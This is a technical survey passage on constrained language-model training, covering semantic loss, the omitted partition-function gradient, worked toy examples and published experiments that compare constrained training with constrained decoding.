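Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) defined the semantic loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, for networks that predict several yes-or-no variables independently. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw of those variables satisfies the rule. They proved that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies all of their axioms, such as that a stricter rule can never have a lower loss. For Model A, the semantic loss is −log(1 − q²), which is 0.288 at q = 1/2 and 0.118 at q = 1/3.

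Xu and colleagues add the semantic loss to an existing loss with a weight w. If the existing loss is a language model's ordinary negative log-probability on valid data, it equals the negative log of the raw score, and the total is:

−log s(x) − w log Z = −log p(x) − (1 + w) log Z

The shortcut sets w = 0, and maximum likelihood for the constrained model sets w = −1. Any positive w pushes towards valid outputs more strongly than the shortcut does.

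This push is most useful when there are no labels to learn from. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, and used the rule that each image shows exactly one digit to learn from the unlabelled ones. This raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, the semantic loss made almost no difference (99.3% and 99.4%).

It is also useful when an application uses rejection sampling, which wastes computation on invalid outputs (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*).

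Without a data term, the same push can go too far. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) considers a red and a green traffic light that must not both be on, which is the rule of the two-letter example with "on" in place of b. If a network predicts the lights independently, Z reaches one only when at least one light is certain to be off. Minimising the semantic loss alone therefore makes the network certain that a particular light is off, without any evidence. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that the effect comes from applying a truncated form of the loss on its own, and that the criticism does not apply to training that combines the loss with an ordinary one. The shortcut always includes a data term, which limits the push without removing it and keeps Model A away from q = 0, where ab and ba would have a score of zero.

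The rule also has to be correct. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), language models wrote the logical rules for a semantic loss. Only one of the rules made the trained predictor less consistent, lowering its consistency score by 0.23.

### Estimating the semantic loss for language models

For independent outputs, a program can often compute Z exactly by compiling the rule into a circuit of sums and products that reuses shared parts of the calculation. This does not work for a language model, whose outputs depend on one another. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, therefore replace the model with a simpler distribution around one of its own samples:

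1. Draw a string from the model.
2. At each position, score every string that differs from the sample only there, and normalise the scores to get a distribution for that position.
3. Treat the positions as independent, with these distributions, and use a circuit to compute the probability that the rule holds.
4. Take the negative logarithm.

For a Sudoku grid, with 81 cells and nine digits, the second step involves 729 strings per sample.

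Model B shows how accurate this is. With r = 1/2, u = 1/4 and v = 3/4, the true valid mass is 0.625. If the sample is aa, each letter is b with probability 1/4 given the other letter, so the estimated probability of bb is 1/16 and the estimated valid mass is 0.94. The estimate is 0.81 for a sample of ab or ba, and 0.44 for bb. Weighted by how often the model produces each string, these estimates average 0.72, so drawing more samples would not bring the average to the true value.

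The loss can still improve training. On Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, it raised the share that a recurrent network solved from 22.4% to 28.2%. Ahmed and colleagues also applied it to GPT-2, with a rule against a list of offensive words. They started from an existing method that fine-tunes the model on its own non-toxic text. An automated classifier, rather than the word list, judged the results:

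| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own non-toxic text | 14.1% | 28.7 |
| The same, with the pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8% | 28.1 |

Adding the loss reduced toxicity without raising perplexity further, although both fine-tuned models were worse than GPT-2 at predicting ordinary text.

Plain sampling avoids the approximation but takes a lot of computation when the valid mass is low. For one experiment in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) trained a network to read handwritten digits from the sums of four-digit numbers. The sampled gradients were useless at first, but after about 700 training steps they closely matched the exact ones because the network had become confident. The paper also proves that, for large problems, almost every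 output may have to be right before sampling becomes practical.

The partition-function gradient therefore takes the most computation to estimate when Z is small, which is also when omitting it can do the most harm. Once Z is close to one, estimating the term is practical but makes less difference. Maene and colleagues also warn that an estimator can have a low squared error by returning zero when the true gradient is small. The shortcut always returns zero for this term, so it has no variance but a relative error of 100%.

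### Valid mass in a typed workflow

Lin and colleagues measured compliance while training Gemma 7B on MGSM, the multilingual school mathematics problems. The workflow had two steps, one to write the reasoning and one to write the answer. They recorded how often outputs failed to parse on the training data:

| End of epoch | Parsing failures | Theorem 2, if this rate equals 1 − Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 1.66G |
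| 2 | 1.0% | 0.02G |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.03G |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.01G |

The last column is only a rough guide because the training loop excludes unlikely tokens and redraws failed outputs, which tends to make failures rarer than in plain sampling. The bound gives no information after the first epoch but is already small after the second.

Lin and colleagues estimated Z directly by drawing 100 plain samples for each validation question. The average log Z approached −0.005 by epoch 9, a valid mass of about 99.5%. Since 1 − Z is never larger than −log Z, the omitted gradient, averaged over these questions, is then at most 0.01G. They also suggest comparing models by their raw likelihood after a few epochs, which is reasonable if the models' average log-likelihoods differ by much more than 0.005.

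These figures come from one model and one task, with a lenient rule that only required the reasoning to parse as a list of strings and the answer as a string. Lin and colleagues don't report these measurements for arithmetic expressions, which are harder to get right.

From epoch 5 onwards, the average excludes some of the nine languages because their training had stopped early. If the saved model is the one with the best accuracy, it comes from several epochs before the last one measured, and its valid mass may be lower.

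The average log Z can be close to zero even if individual questions have a low valid mass. Each language has 30 validation questions, so an average of −0.005 is possible when 29 questions have a valid mass of exactly one and the other has 0.86. If the average is over 150 questions, one question's valid mass could be as low as 0.47. The average update would still satisfy the bound, but the bias for that question could be large.

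### Measuring valid mass for each input

A practitioner can measure the bias of training by estimating Z separately for each training input. Validation inputs instead show whether compliance carries over to new questions. The estimate is the fraction of samples that are valid when drawn at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, without retries. Repeating this at several points in training, including for the saved model, shows when the bound becomes useful.

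A hundred runs can identify inputs with serious problems but can't confirm very high compliance. If all 100 are valid, we can be 95% confident only that Z is above 0.97. Reaching the same confidence for 0.995 takes 598 runs, all valid. It also helps to report the lowest estimates alongside the average. Averaging 1 − Z works better than averaging log Z, because a single input with no valid runs would make the average log Z infinite.

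A high valid mass means less when the rule is easy to satisfy by chance. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) rescales such probabilities so that guessing scores zero and perfect compliance scores one. Random letters satisfy the two-letter rule with probability 3/4, so Model A scores zero at q = 1/2, where its valid mass is also 3/4. At q = 1/3, its valid mass is 8/9 and it scores 5/9.

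The same runs can also estimate the omitted gradient itself, which avoids the need to know G. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimator for the probability of a correct answer that works equally well for the probability of a valid one:

∇ log Z ≈ (average gradient over valid runs) − (average gradient over all runs)

This is the sample version of (1 − Z)(V − I). The second average is zero in expectation, and subtracting it usually reduces the noise. Comparing the result with the gradient from the training data shows how much of each update is bias.

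If no run is valid, the estimator returns zero, so on average it understates the gradient. According to a formula in *SERA* (2026), the expected estimate from N runs is the true gradient multiplied by 1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ⁻¹. With eight runs, that factor is 73% at Z = 0.17 but only 7% at Z = 0.01. *SERA* therefore gives more runs to inputs with a lower success rate. Without those extra runs, the estimated bias could be smallest for inputs where the model almost never produces a valid output.

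## Counterexamples: inflexible models, products of models and powers of models

Theorem 1 requires Z to be at most one and the best model to be fully compliant. Constrained language models, products of models and powers of models with exponents above one satisfy the first condition by construction, but can violate the second. Training on the raw score can then lead to the wrong distribution, even with unlimited data and a model family that contains the right one.

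### Independent letters and a forbidden string

Model A draws both letters independently, choosing b with probability q each time, and the rule forbids bb. The data contain aa, ab and ba in equal shares. At q = 1/2 the model matches the data exactly after division by Z = 3/4, so the normalised likelihood is highest there.

The average log score is:

(4/3) log(1 − q) + (2/3) log q

Its slope is 2/(3q) − 4/(3(1 − q)), which is zero at q = 1/3. Two of the six letters in the data are b's, so fitting independent letters with no rule would also give q = 1/3.

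| String | Share of the data | Score at q = 1/3 | Probability after dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| ab | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| ba | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 8/9 | 1 |

Before the rule applies, the fitted model has the right share of b's. Removing bb lowers their share to a quarter of the letters in the final distribution.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from the data is 0.057 nats. For 100 strings, the correct model gives the data a probability about 290 times higher. More data would only bring the estimate of q closer to 1/3.

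We can see why training accepts this error by splitting the underlying model's divergence from the data into the part that remains after dividing by Z and −log Z:

| q | Remaining divergence | −log Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 1/3 | 0.057 | 0.118 | 0.174 |

Maximising the raw score minimises the sum. Moving from q = 1/2 to q = 1/3 adds 0.057 to the first part and subtracts 0.170 from the second. A model with independent letters can make bb rarer only by making b rarer everywhere. Model B avoids this trade-off because it has a separate parameter for b after b.

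The error grows with string length. Suppose the rule forbids two b's in a row and all valid strings are equally common, so q = 1/2 still fits perfectly. Training on the raw score then gives an error of 0.095 nats for three letters and 0.141 for four, and each further letter adds roughly 0.04.

### Data with part of the range cut off

Statisticians meet the same problem in truncated data, which leave out values beyond some limit. Suppose heights in a population follow a Gaussian with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, and an army records only recruits taller than 170 cm. The right model for the records is that Gaussian with everything below 170 cm cut off, divided by the remaining area Z. With enough records, maximum likelihood recovers the true mean and standard deviation.

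Leaving out Z means fitting an ordinary Gaussian to the recruits' heights as if nothing had been cut off. The fitted mean is the recruits' average height, 175.6 cm, and the standard deviation is 4.2 cm. According to this fit, 9% of the population is shorter than 170 cm, but the true figure is half.

The fit also gets the recruits' heights wrong, even after we cut it off at 170 cm and divide by Z. The fitted curve peaks at 175.6 cm, whereas the true curve peaks at 170 cm and falls from there. The error is 0.090 nats.

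A Gaussian has no sharp edges, so it can put less probability on the excluded heights only if its mean moves away from them and its standard deviation shrinks. The size of the error depends on how much of the distribution the limit cuts off. With a limit of 156 cm, two standard deviations below the mean, Z is 0.977 at the true parameters, and the uncorrected fit gives a mean of 170.4 cm and a standard deviation of 6.6 cm.

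### Products of models count the evidence twice

More flexibility would solve the problem in both of these examples, but it does not help when the score is a product of two normalised models.

Suppose each string is a single letter, and 80% of the data are *a*'s and 20% are *b*'s. If the two models assign *a* the probabilities x and y, their product scores *a* as xy and *b* as (1 − x)(1 − y). The log of the product is the sum of the two models' log-probabilities, so training on the raw score fits each model to the data separately, and both learn 0.8 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*. The product's scores are then 0.64 and 0.04. Dividing by Z = 0.68 gives probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, an error of 0.115 nats.

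In the data, a is four times as common as b. Multiplying two models multiplies their odds, so the data are fitted correctly if each model has odds of 2 to 1, or probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The scores are then 4/9 and 1/9, which have the right ratio. Other pairs with the same combined odds, such as 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, fit equally well. The shortcut instead trains each model to odds of 4 to 1, so their product has odds of 16 to 1. With five models, the probability of a would be 0.999.

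For a product of two models, Z reaches one only if both models give all their probability to the same string, so full compliance is possible only when the data consist of one string repeated. If the models are flexible, the shortcut produces the data distribution squared and renormalised, which is wrong unless all the strings in the data are equally common. In that case the result is right even when Z is below one, so full compliance is sufficient but not necessary for a correct result.

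Geoffrey Hinton introduced products of models in 2002 under the name "products of experts". Multiplying several models can give a sharper distribution than the individual models, which averaging them cannot do. *Products of Hidden Markov Models* applies the idea to sequences. A hidden Markov model is a chain model that is in one hidden state at each step, so it needs 2ᴷ states to carry K bits of information about the past. In a product, several small models can each carry a different part of that information.

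A product of models works best if the models specialise, but maximising the raw score trains each model separately to predict all of the data. *Products of Hidden Markov Models* therefore trains with contrastive divergence, which keeps an approximation of the partition-function gradient. For this approximation, each training step draws a path of hidden states for each model given a training sequence, multiplies the models' output distributions along these paths, renormalises, and draws a new sequence. The new sequence depends on all the models, so each model's update depends on what the others already predict.

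### Geometric means and powers

The double counting disappears if we replace the product with a weighted geometric mean, whose weights sum to one:

s(x) = p₁(x)ʷ × p₂(x)¹⁻ʷ

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average with the same weights, w p₁(x) + (1 − w) p₂(x). This average sums to one over all strings, so Z is at most one, and it equals one exactly when the two models agree on every string.

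Training on the raw score again gives both models the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is also 0.8 and 0.2, with Z = 1. The repaired version of Theorem 1 applies, and the shortcut is consistent as long as both models can match the data.

The shortcut can also fail for a geometric mean if one of the models is inflexible. Suppose the first model always gives both letters a probability of 1/2, and the two weights are equal. The second model still learns a probability of 0.8 for the letter *a*, so the geometric mean gives *a* only 0.67. To bring the mean to 0.8, the second model would need to learn 16/17, or about 0.94. The shortcut therefore makes this mean too uncertain, whereas it makes the product too confident. The error is 0.044 nats even though Z is close to 1, at 0.949.

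A power of one model, p(x)^α, behaves like a product of α identical copies. The log score is α log p(x), and the factor α does not change where the maximum is. Training therefore fits p to the data distribution, and p(x)^α becomes that distribution raised to the power α.

| Score | Each model learns for a | Final probability of a | Each model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ × p₂ | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
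| √(p₁ × p₂) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| p² | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| √p | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

In the last row, Z is 1.34 after training on the raw score. A model raised to a power below one is not sub-normalised, so log Z rewards it for spreading its probability out.

These results are errors only if the combined model is supposed to reproduce the data, which is not the goal when someone trains an ordinary language model and then deliberately sharpens it.

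### Piecewise training of conditional random fields

Researchers had already studied this kind of double counting in models that label sequences. A conditional random field scores a set of labels for an input, such as a part of speech for each word of a sentence. The score is a product of factors, each of which depends on the input and a few of the labels. If the factors form loops, Z is usually impractical to compute.

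Sutton and McCallum (2012), in *Piecewise Training for Undirected Models*, analyse a simple way around this. Piecewise training fits each factor as if it were a complete model, dividing it by a small sum Zₐ over only the labels it covers. It then multiplies the trained factors together to label new text. With ψₐ for factor a, the objective is:

Σ (log ψₐ − log Zₐ)

Each ψₐ/Zₐ is a normalised model of a few labels, so their product is the raw score of a product of normalised models. Sutton and McCallum prove that Z is at most the product of the Zₐ. Multiplying out the Zₐ gives every term of Z, plus extra terms in which two factors assign different values to a label they share. No term is negative, so the extra terms can't make the product smaller than Z. The product of normalised models is therefore sub-normalised.

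The piecewise objective is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood. But Sutton and McCallum warn that the bound may be strictly below the log-likelihood at every parameter setting, so maximising the bound need not maximise the log-likelihood.

Sutton and McCallum, in *Piecewise Training for Structured Prediction*, work out what piecewise training learns from unlimited data. The method is equivalent to maximum likelihood on a modified model in which every factor has its own copy of each label. If the labels are in fact independent, the estimate for each label converges to its true probability raised to the power of the number of factors that include it, then renormalised.

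In a chain with one factor for each pair of neighbours, an inner label belongs to two factors, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94. A label at either end belongs to only one factor, so its probability stays at 0.8. In a grid, an inner label has four neighbours, so 0.8 becomes 0.996.

This bias did little damage in their experiments. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many of the items a model finds are correct with how many of the correct items it finds. The comparison included pseudolikelihood, an older method that predicts each label from the true values of its neighbours:

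| Task | Piecewise | Maximum likelihood | Pseudolikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text (chain) | 91.2 | 90.6 | 84.7 |
| Noun phrases (two linked chains) | 88.1 | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| Seminar locations in emails (irregular loops) | 87.7 | 86.6 | 67.1 |
| Seminar speakers in emails (irregular loops) | 75.4 | 78.2 | 25.5 |

Maximum likelihood was exact only in the first row, where the earlier paper gives 89.9 instead of 90.6. For the other rows, Sutton and McCallum approximated Z with belief propagation, an algorithm in which neighbouring parts of the model repeatedly exchange estimates. Piecewise training took about half as long on both looped models (3.5 hours instead of 6.8 on the seminar emails).

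F1 is not very sensitive to double counting, because it depends only on which labels the model predicts. Squaring a distribution leaves its most likely outcome unchanged, so a model that gives a label a probability of 94% instead of 80% still predicts that label. The results are therefore good evidence that piecewise training works for predicting labels, but weak evidence that its probabilities are right. An application that samples from the model or relies on its probabilities could do worse.

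In Sutton and McCallum's tasks, the input text alone contains a great deal of information about each label. They expect piecewise training to be much less effective for a model that has to generate the text itself, where each piece has less information to use.

Pseudolikelihood is consistent if the model family contains the true distribution, yet it had the lowest score on every task. A consistent method can need more data than is available, or fit poorly when the family doesn't contain the true distribution. Sutton and McCallum compared pseudolikelihood on artificial data with a faster variant of piecewise training, which gave almost the same results as the original on that data. The variant was more accurate than pseudolikelihood with small training sets but less accurate with larger ones. We would expect this if piecewise training approaches its limit with less data but the limit is worse.

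Sutton and McCallum also tried a weighted version of piecewise training, whose objective is the raw score of a geometric mean with weights summing to one. It did worse on every task, with F1 for seminar locations falling from 87.7 to 75.5. Each model in this mean describes one piece and is uniform over all the other labels, so the models can't agree as the consistency result requires. With several hundred pieces, each weight was about 0.01. Training then multiplies a piece's log scores by about 100 before normalising them, and they suspect that the largest score dominates the sum.

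### Rules that defeat compact autoregressive models

A large language model is far more flexible than Model A, but complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that it can follow every rule without distorting the rest of its distribution.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) discusses two cases in which a left-to-right model can match a constrained distribution exactly. In the first, the rule only fixes the beginning of the text, so the model can continue from there. In the second, the model is an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the last few, and an algorithm can merge a rule such as "the text must contain this word" into its finite set of states. Neural language models have no such set of states, and Kim and colleagues know of no general method for them, even for a rule that forbids a single word.

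Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that autoregressive models cannot capture some rules. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Checking a given choice is quick, but no known algorithm can always quickly find a choice that works.

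The construction is a constrained language model in the sense used here. At each step, the underlying model writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3. The rule accepts a string only if the string encodes a formula followed by values that make the formula true. A program can score any string quickly, and Z is at most one.

Now suppose an autoregressive model gave positive probability to exactly the valid strings. We could use it to test any formula F as follows:

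1. Write the new formula "the first variable is false, or F is true", where the first variable does not appear in F.
2. Give the encoded formula to the model and read off the probability that the next symbol is 1, meaning that the first variable is true.

The new formula always has a solution in which the first variable is false. It has one in which the first variable is true if and only if F has a solution. The next-symbol probability is therefore positive exactly when F can be satisfied, so evaluating the model once would solve a problem believed to be hard.

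The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Roughly, this means that programs whose size grows only polynomially with input length cannot solve satisfiability efficiently at every length, even with a separate program for each length. The result covers autoregressive models whose running time and number of parameters grow polynomially with the length of the text, however much training produced those parameters. It does not cover models with exponentially many parameters, because they could store every answer in a table.

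Kim and colleagues prove a version that needs only the weaker and more familiar assumption that P ≠ NP, but it applies to a single fixed model for all lengths. Lin, Jaech and colleagues also show that, for some distributions, no compact model can reliably estimate the next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor, even if it uses random numbers.

Hidden steps can help if they come before the text. A model can easily choose values for the variables first and then write a formula that they satisfy. But this does not help a workflow that receives the formula. If such a workflow always found a solution after a polynomial amount of reasoning, running it would solve the hard problem.

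These results concern the hardest cases. A model's set of possible strings could differ from the set of valid strings without much effect on Z, because the strings that differ might be extremely rare. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a stronger example, based on texts that state a number and then its two prime factors. A program can generate such texts easily by picking the primes first, but an autoregressive model has to write the number first and then factor it. If factoring is hard for typical large numbers, the total variation distance between any ordinary autoregressive model and the distribution of these texts is at least 0.99 once the primes are long enough.

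This example is like a large-scale version of Model A. Suppose the underlying model generates random digits for the number and both factors, and the rule accepts only texts in which the factors are prime and their product is the number. All valid texts have the same score, so dividing by Z gives exactly the right distribution. This model is therefore a perfect solution under the normalised likelihood, even though its valid mass is tiny.

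Training on the raw score can't approach that solution while also approaching full compliance. By a standard inequality, a distance of 0.99 implies a divergence of at least 3.9 nats. This divergence is the remaining error plus −log Z, so at least one of these two terms must be large. If the model learns to factor only some of the numbers, applying the rule will make those numbers too common, because the model rarely completes the others correctly.

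Lin, Jaech and colleagues leave open whether most quickly checkable rules cause this kind of trouble or only a few.

### Ordinary formats

Unlike satisfiability, most output formats do not require a model to solve a hidden problem before choosing a token. To write a valid list or arithmetic expression, the model mainly has to track which brackets are open and what kind of symbol may come next, because almost any valid beginning is easy to complete.

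Lin and colleagues measured a valid mass of about 99.5% for the typed workflow, which is consistent with this account. They added only 573,440 trainable parameters to Gemma 7B for each step of the workflow, less than 0.01% of the model's size. Gemma 7B can already write lists and strings, so the added parameters do not have to learn the format from scratch.

Rules about content can be much harder to learn, even when they are simple to state. Kim and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to approximate its own distribution over 30-token texts that contain the string "amazing". They minimised the divergence from the target to the underlying model, which is equivalent to maximising the average raw score on the target distribution. The probability mass on valid texts rose from 0.0023 to 0.416. It rose from 0.005 to 0.306 for GPT-2 with the rule that a story with a negative opening must end very positively.

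These are large improvements, but −log Z was still 0.88 and 1.18 nats, far from full compliance. The experiments used a limited number of training samples, so they do not show whether the models were unable to comply or had not finished learning. Either way, a practitioner who stopped training there could not use Theorem 1 to justify dropping the partition-function gradient.

The introduction to the typed-workflow paper cites the 2021 result and states that full compliance is impossible in theory for complex types on autoregressive models, but the paper's Theorem 1 assumes full compliance. The two are compatible if the types are simple, but the system accepts any check that a program can run. Lin and colleagues' warning about harder problems and smaller trainable additions therefore matters in practice. Their additions already had the lowest possible rank, so making them smaller would mean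 changing fewer of the model's weight matrices.

A high valid mass at the end of training does not settle the question either. Suppose the only choice is between two fixed models for the data aa, ab and ba in equal shares:

| Model | aa | ab | ba | bb | Valid mass | Average log score | Error after dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | −1.243 | 0.145 |
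| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.386 | 0 |

The first model has the higher raw score and never breaks the rule, but its distribution is wrong. The second fits perfectly once we divide by Z. When training moves through a continuous range of parameters, a valid mass near one means that the partition-function gradient is small at that point, but a model elsewhere with a lower valid mass could still be better. To find such a model, we would have to compare normalised likelihoods, for example by training a second model with the missing gradient included.

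## Experiments: enforcing a constraint in training or only in decoding

Many systems train an ordinary model on valid data and enforce the constraint only in decoding, by discarding whatever violates it. This is equivalent to dropping the partition-function gradient. Ordinary training maximises log m(x), where m(x) is the model's probability for a valid sequence x and serves as the unnormalised score. Training with the constraint maximises log m(x) − log Z, where Z is the total probability the model assigns to valid sequences. If both models then apply the constraint in the same way in decoding, any difference between them comes from the log Z term.

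Researchers have compared the two procedures, called constrained decoding and constrained training, since at least 2005. Most experiments score only the most likely output, so they can miss errors in the probabilities. Some also change more than this one term.

### Two toy languages

*Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages* (Papay, Klinger and Padó, 2021) restricts a conditional random field, a chain model that labels sequences, to the label sequences that a finite automaton accepts. The automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and tracks only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The paper uses the automaton's transitions as the labels of a larger chain, so the forward algorithm sums over valid sequences only, and constrained training can use the exact log Z.

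An ordinary conditional random field already divides each score by the sum over all label sequences. Constrained training divides by the sum over valid sequences instead. The ratio of the second sum to the first is the valid mass, which is below one. Ordinary training therefore leaves out only the logarithm of the valid mass, and the scores can't grow without limit.

Papay and colleagues prove that constrained training never fits the data distribution worse than constrained decoding, as measured by likelihood. Both procedures divide a model's probabilities by the total probability it gives to valid sequences, and constrained training picks the parameters for which the result fits best. The proof assumes that training finds the best parameters, and it does not guarantee higher accuracy or a better fit to new examples after training on a small sample.

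In one of their toy languages, the only valid sequences are acd, bcd and bce, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The middle letter is always c, and a chain model only connects neighbours, so without the rule it has to choose the first and last letters independently. Ordinary training learns how often each letter occurs, which is 0.4 for a and 0.7 for d. We can work out the rest by hand:

| Sequence | Data | Ordinary training, before the rule | Ordinary training, after the rule | Constrained training, before the rule | Constrained training, after the rule |
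|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acd | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| bcd | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| bce | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ace | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

The models Papay and colleagues trained reached the same final probabilities. This is Model A's problem again, with a separate parameter for each letter. Constrained training gives the forbidden sequence ace a large share of the probability and relies on the rule to remove it, so the valid mass is 0.71 instead of 0.88.

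The most likely sequence also changes, from acd in the data to bcd under ordinary training followed by the rule. The sequence bcd combines the more common first letter with the more common last letter. Leaving out log Z can therefore produce a wrong prediction as well as wrong probabilities.

In the other toy language, a valid sequence repeats either ac or bc k times, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Ordinary training makes each odd-numbered letter an a with probability 3/4, independently of the others. After the rule removes the mixed sequences, the odds in favour of the a-sequence are 3ᵏ to 1 instead of 3 to 1:

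| Repetitions, k | Valid mass | Probability of the a-sequence (correct value 0.75) | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.900 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.964 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.99998 | 2.18 |

The model counts the same evidence k times, as a product of k models does. Each additional repetition adds about 0.27 nats, and Papay and colleagues observed the same steady growth in their trained models. Constrained training matched the data at every length. To do this for k = 5, it has to lower the probability of an a at each position to 0.555, which reduces the valid mass to 0.07.

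### Labelling who did what

Papay and colleagues also tested a practical task, semantic role labelling. Given a sentence and one of its verbs, the model marks who performed the action, what it affected, when it happened and so on. Each main role can occur at most once per verb, and a label for the continuation of a role can appear only after an earlier part of that role. The full set of rules would have required an automaton with more than four billion states. They reduced this to 672 by leaving out rare labels and some of the rules, which capped recall at 99%.

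The model was RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, with a conditional random field as its output layer. The results on the OntoNotes corpus are averages over five runs:

| Use of the rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.33 | 85.95 | 86.63 |
| Decoding only | 87.28 | 87.13 | 87.20 |
| Training and decoding | 87.22 | 87.79 | 87.51 |

Keeping log Z in training added 0.31 points, which was statistically significant. An ordinary model that could also predict the rare labels scored 87.27.

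The gain from using the rules in decoding is harder to explain. Exact decoding with the rules changes an output only if it would otherwise have broken a rule, and only 0.84% of the outputs did. Changing so few outputs is unlikely to raise recall by 1.18 points. The comparison between the last two rows does not have this problem, because training with the rules can change any output.

An earlier experiment on the same kind of task went the other way. In *Integer Linear Programming Inference for Conditional Random Fields*, Roth and Yih (2005) used five rules, such as "no role occurs twice" and "every verb has at least one role". They found the highest-scoring valid labelling with integer linear programming, a method for optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints. This method does not compute the sum over all valid labellings, so they could not include the rules in maximum likelihood training.

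Perceptron training could include the constraints because it needs only the highest-scoring labelling. When that labelling is wrong, the perceptron raises the score of the correct labelling and lowers the score of the wrong one. Lowering the wrong one's score replaces the partition-function gradient, using a single competitor instead of an average over all labellings. If training includes the constraints, the competitor must satisfy them.

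| Training method | F1 without rules | F1, rules in decoding only | F1, rules in training and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field, maximum likelihood | 66.46 | 71.94 | – |
| Conditional random field, perceptron | 69.14 | 73.91 | 69.82 |
| Separate classifier for each phrase, perceptron | 58.15 | 74.49 | – |

Including the rules in training lowered F1 by about four points and increased training time from 38 to 145 hours. Training for the best system used neither the rules nor the neighbouring labels and took 48 minutes.

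Roth and Yih suggest that training with the rules may need more examples. Another possible reason is the perceptron update. If the rules correct the model's mistake, the best valid labelling is right, so the perceptron learns nothing from an example that its own scores got wrong. Maximum likelihood training would still update the model in this case. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning with rules in general, but only indirect evidence about log Z.

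### Easy and hard local decisions

*Learning and Inference over Constrained Output* (Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues, 2005) compares classifiers trained separately with classifiers trained together under the constraints. Joint training did better when the individual decisions were hard to learn, but it could need many examples before the difference became noticeable.

Their theory describes the same trade-off. The error bound for separate training cannot fall below the error of the best possible independent classifiers. The bound for joint training has no such floor, but it shrinks more slowly as the data grow. If every decision is easy on its own, the floor is close to zero and joint training has little to gain. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) makes the general point that "the best constrained model is not the constrained best model". It adds that running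 constrained inference throughout training usually takes a lot of computation for sequences and graphs, and mentions a method that reduces this by running exact inference only once every few iterations.

Named entity recognition shows in more detail what makes a decision easy. The task is to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Each word gets a tag that shows whether it begins, continues or ends a name, is a whole name, or lies outside any name. Some sequences of tags are illegal, since a name can't end before it has begun.

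For this task, Lester, Pressel and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers*, compared a conditional random field with a model that predicts each tag separately. The separate predictions come from softmaxes, so their product is a normalised distribution over all tag sequences, legal and illegal. Decoding then finds the most likely legal sequence. Both models used the same recurrent network to read the text. The scores are averages over ten runs:

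| Dataset | Conditional random field, F1 | Separate tags and rule in decoding, F1 | Ambiguous words settled by the previous tag | Names with an unambiguous last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 | 91.61 | 91.44 | 71.2% | 94.0% |
| WNUT-17 | 40.33 | 40.59 | 74.3% | 97.0% |
| Snips | 96.04 | 96.07 | 26.7% | 91.1% |
| OntoNotes | 87.43 | 86.13 | 15.9% | 55.9% |

Separate tags took about half as long to train and did as well on three of the four datasets. The 1.30-point gap on OntoNotes is much larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.26 and 0.17.

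Lester and colleagues use the last two columns to explain the results. A word is ambiguous if it has different tags in different places, like "Chicago" in "the Chicago River" and "the Chicago Bears". The rule helps most when the previous tag leaves only one legal tag for an ambiguous word. This is rare in OntoNotes, where the ends of names are also less clear. The number of name types is not the cause, because Snips has 39 and OntoNotes only 18. Snips also shows that the rule can help even if the previous tag doesn't determine the tags of most ambiguous words, as long as the ends of names are easy to recognise.

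The two models differ in more than log Z, because the conditional random field also learns a score for each pair of neighbouring tags. It can learn, for example, that one type of name often follows another, which the model with separate tags can't represent. Some or all of the gap on OntoNotes may come from this difference.

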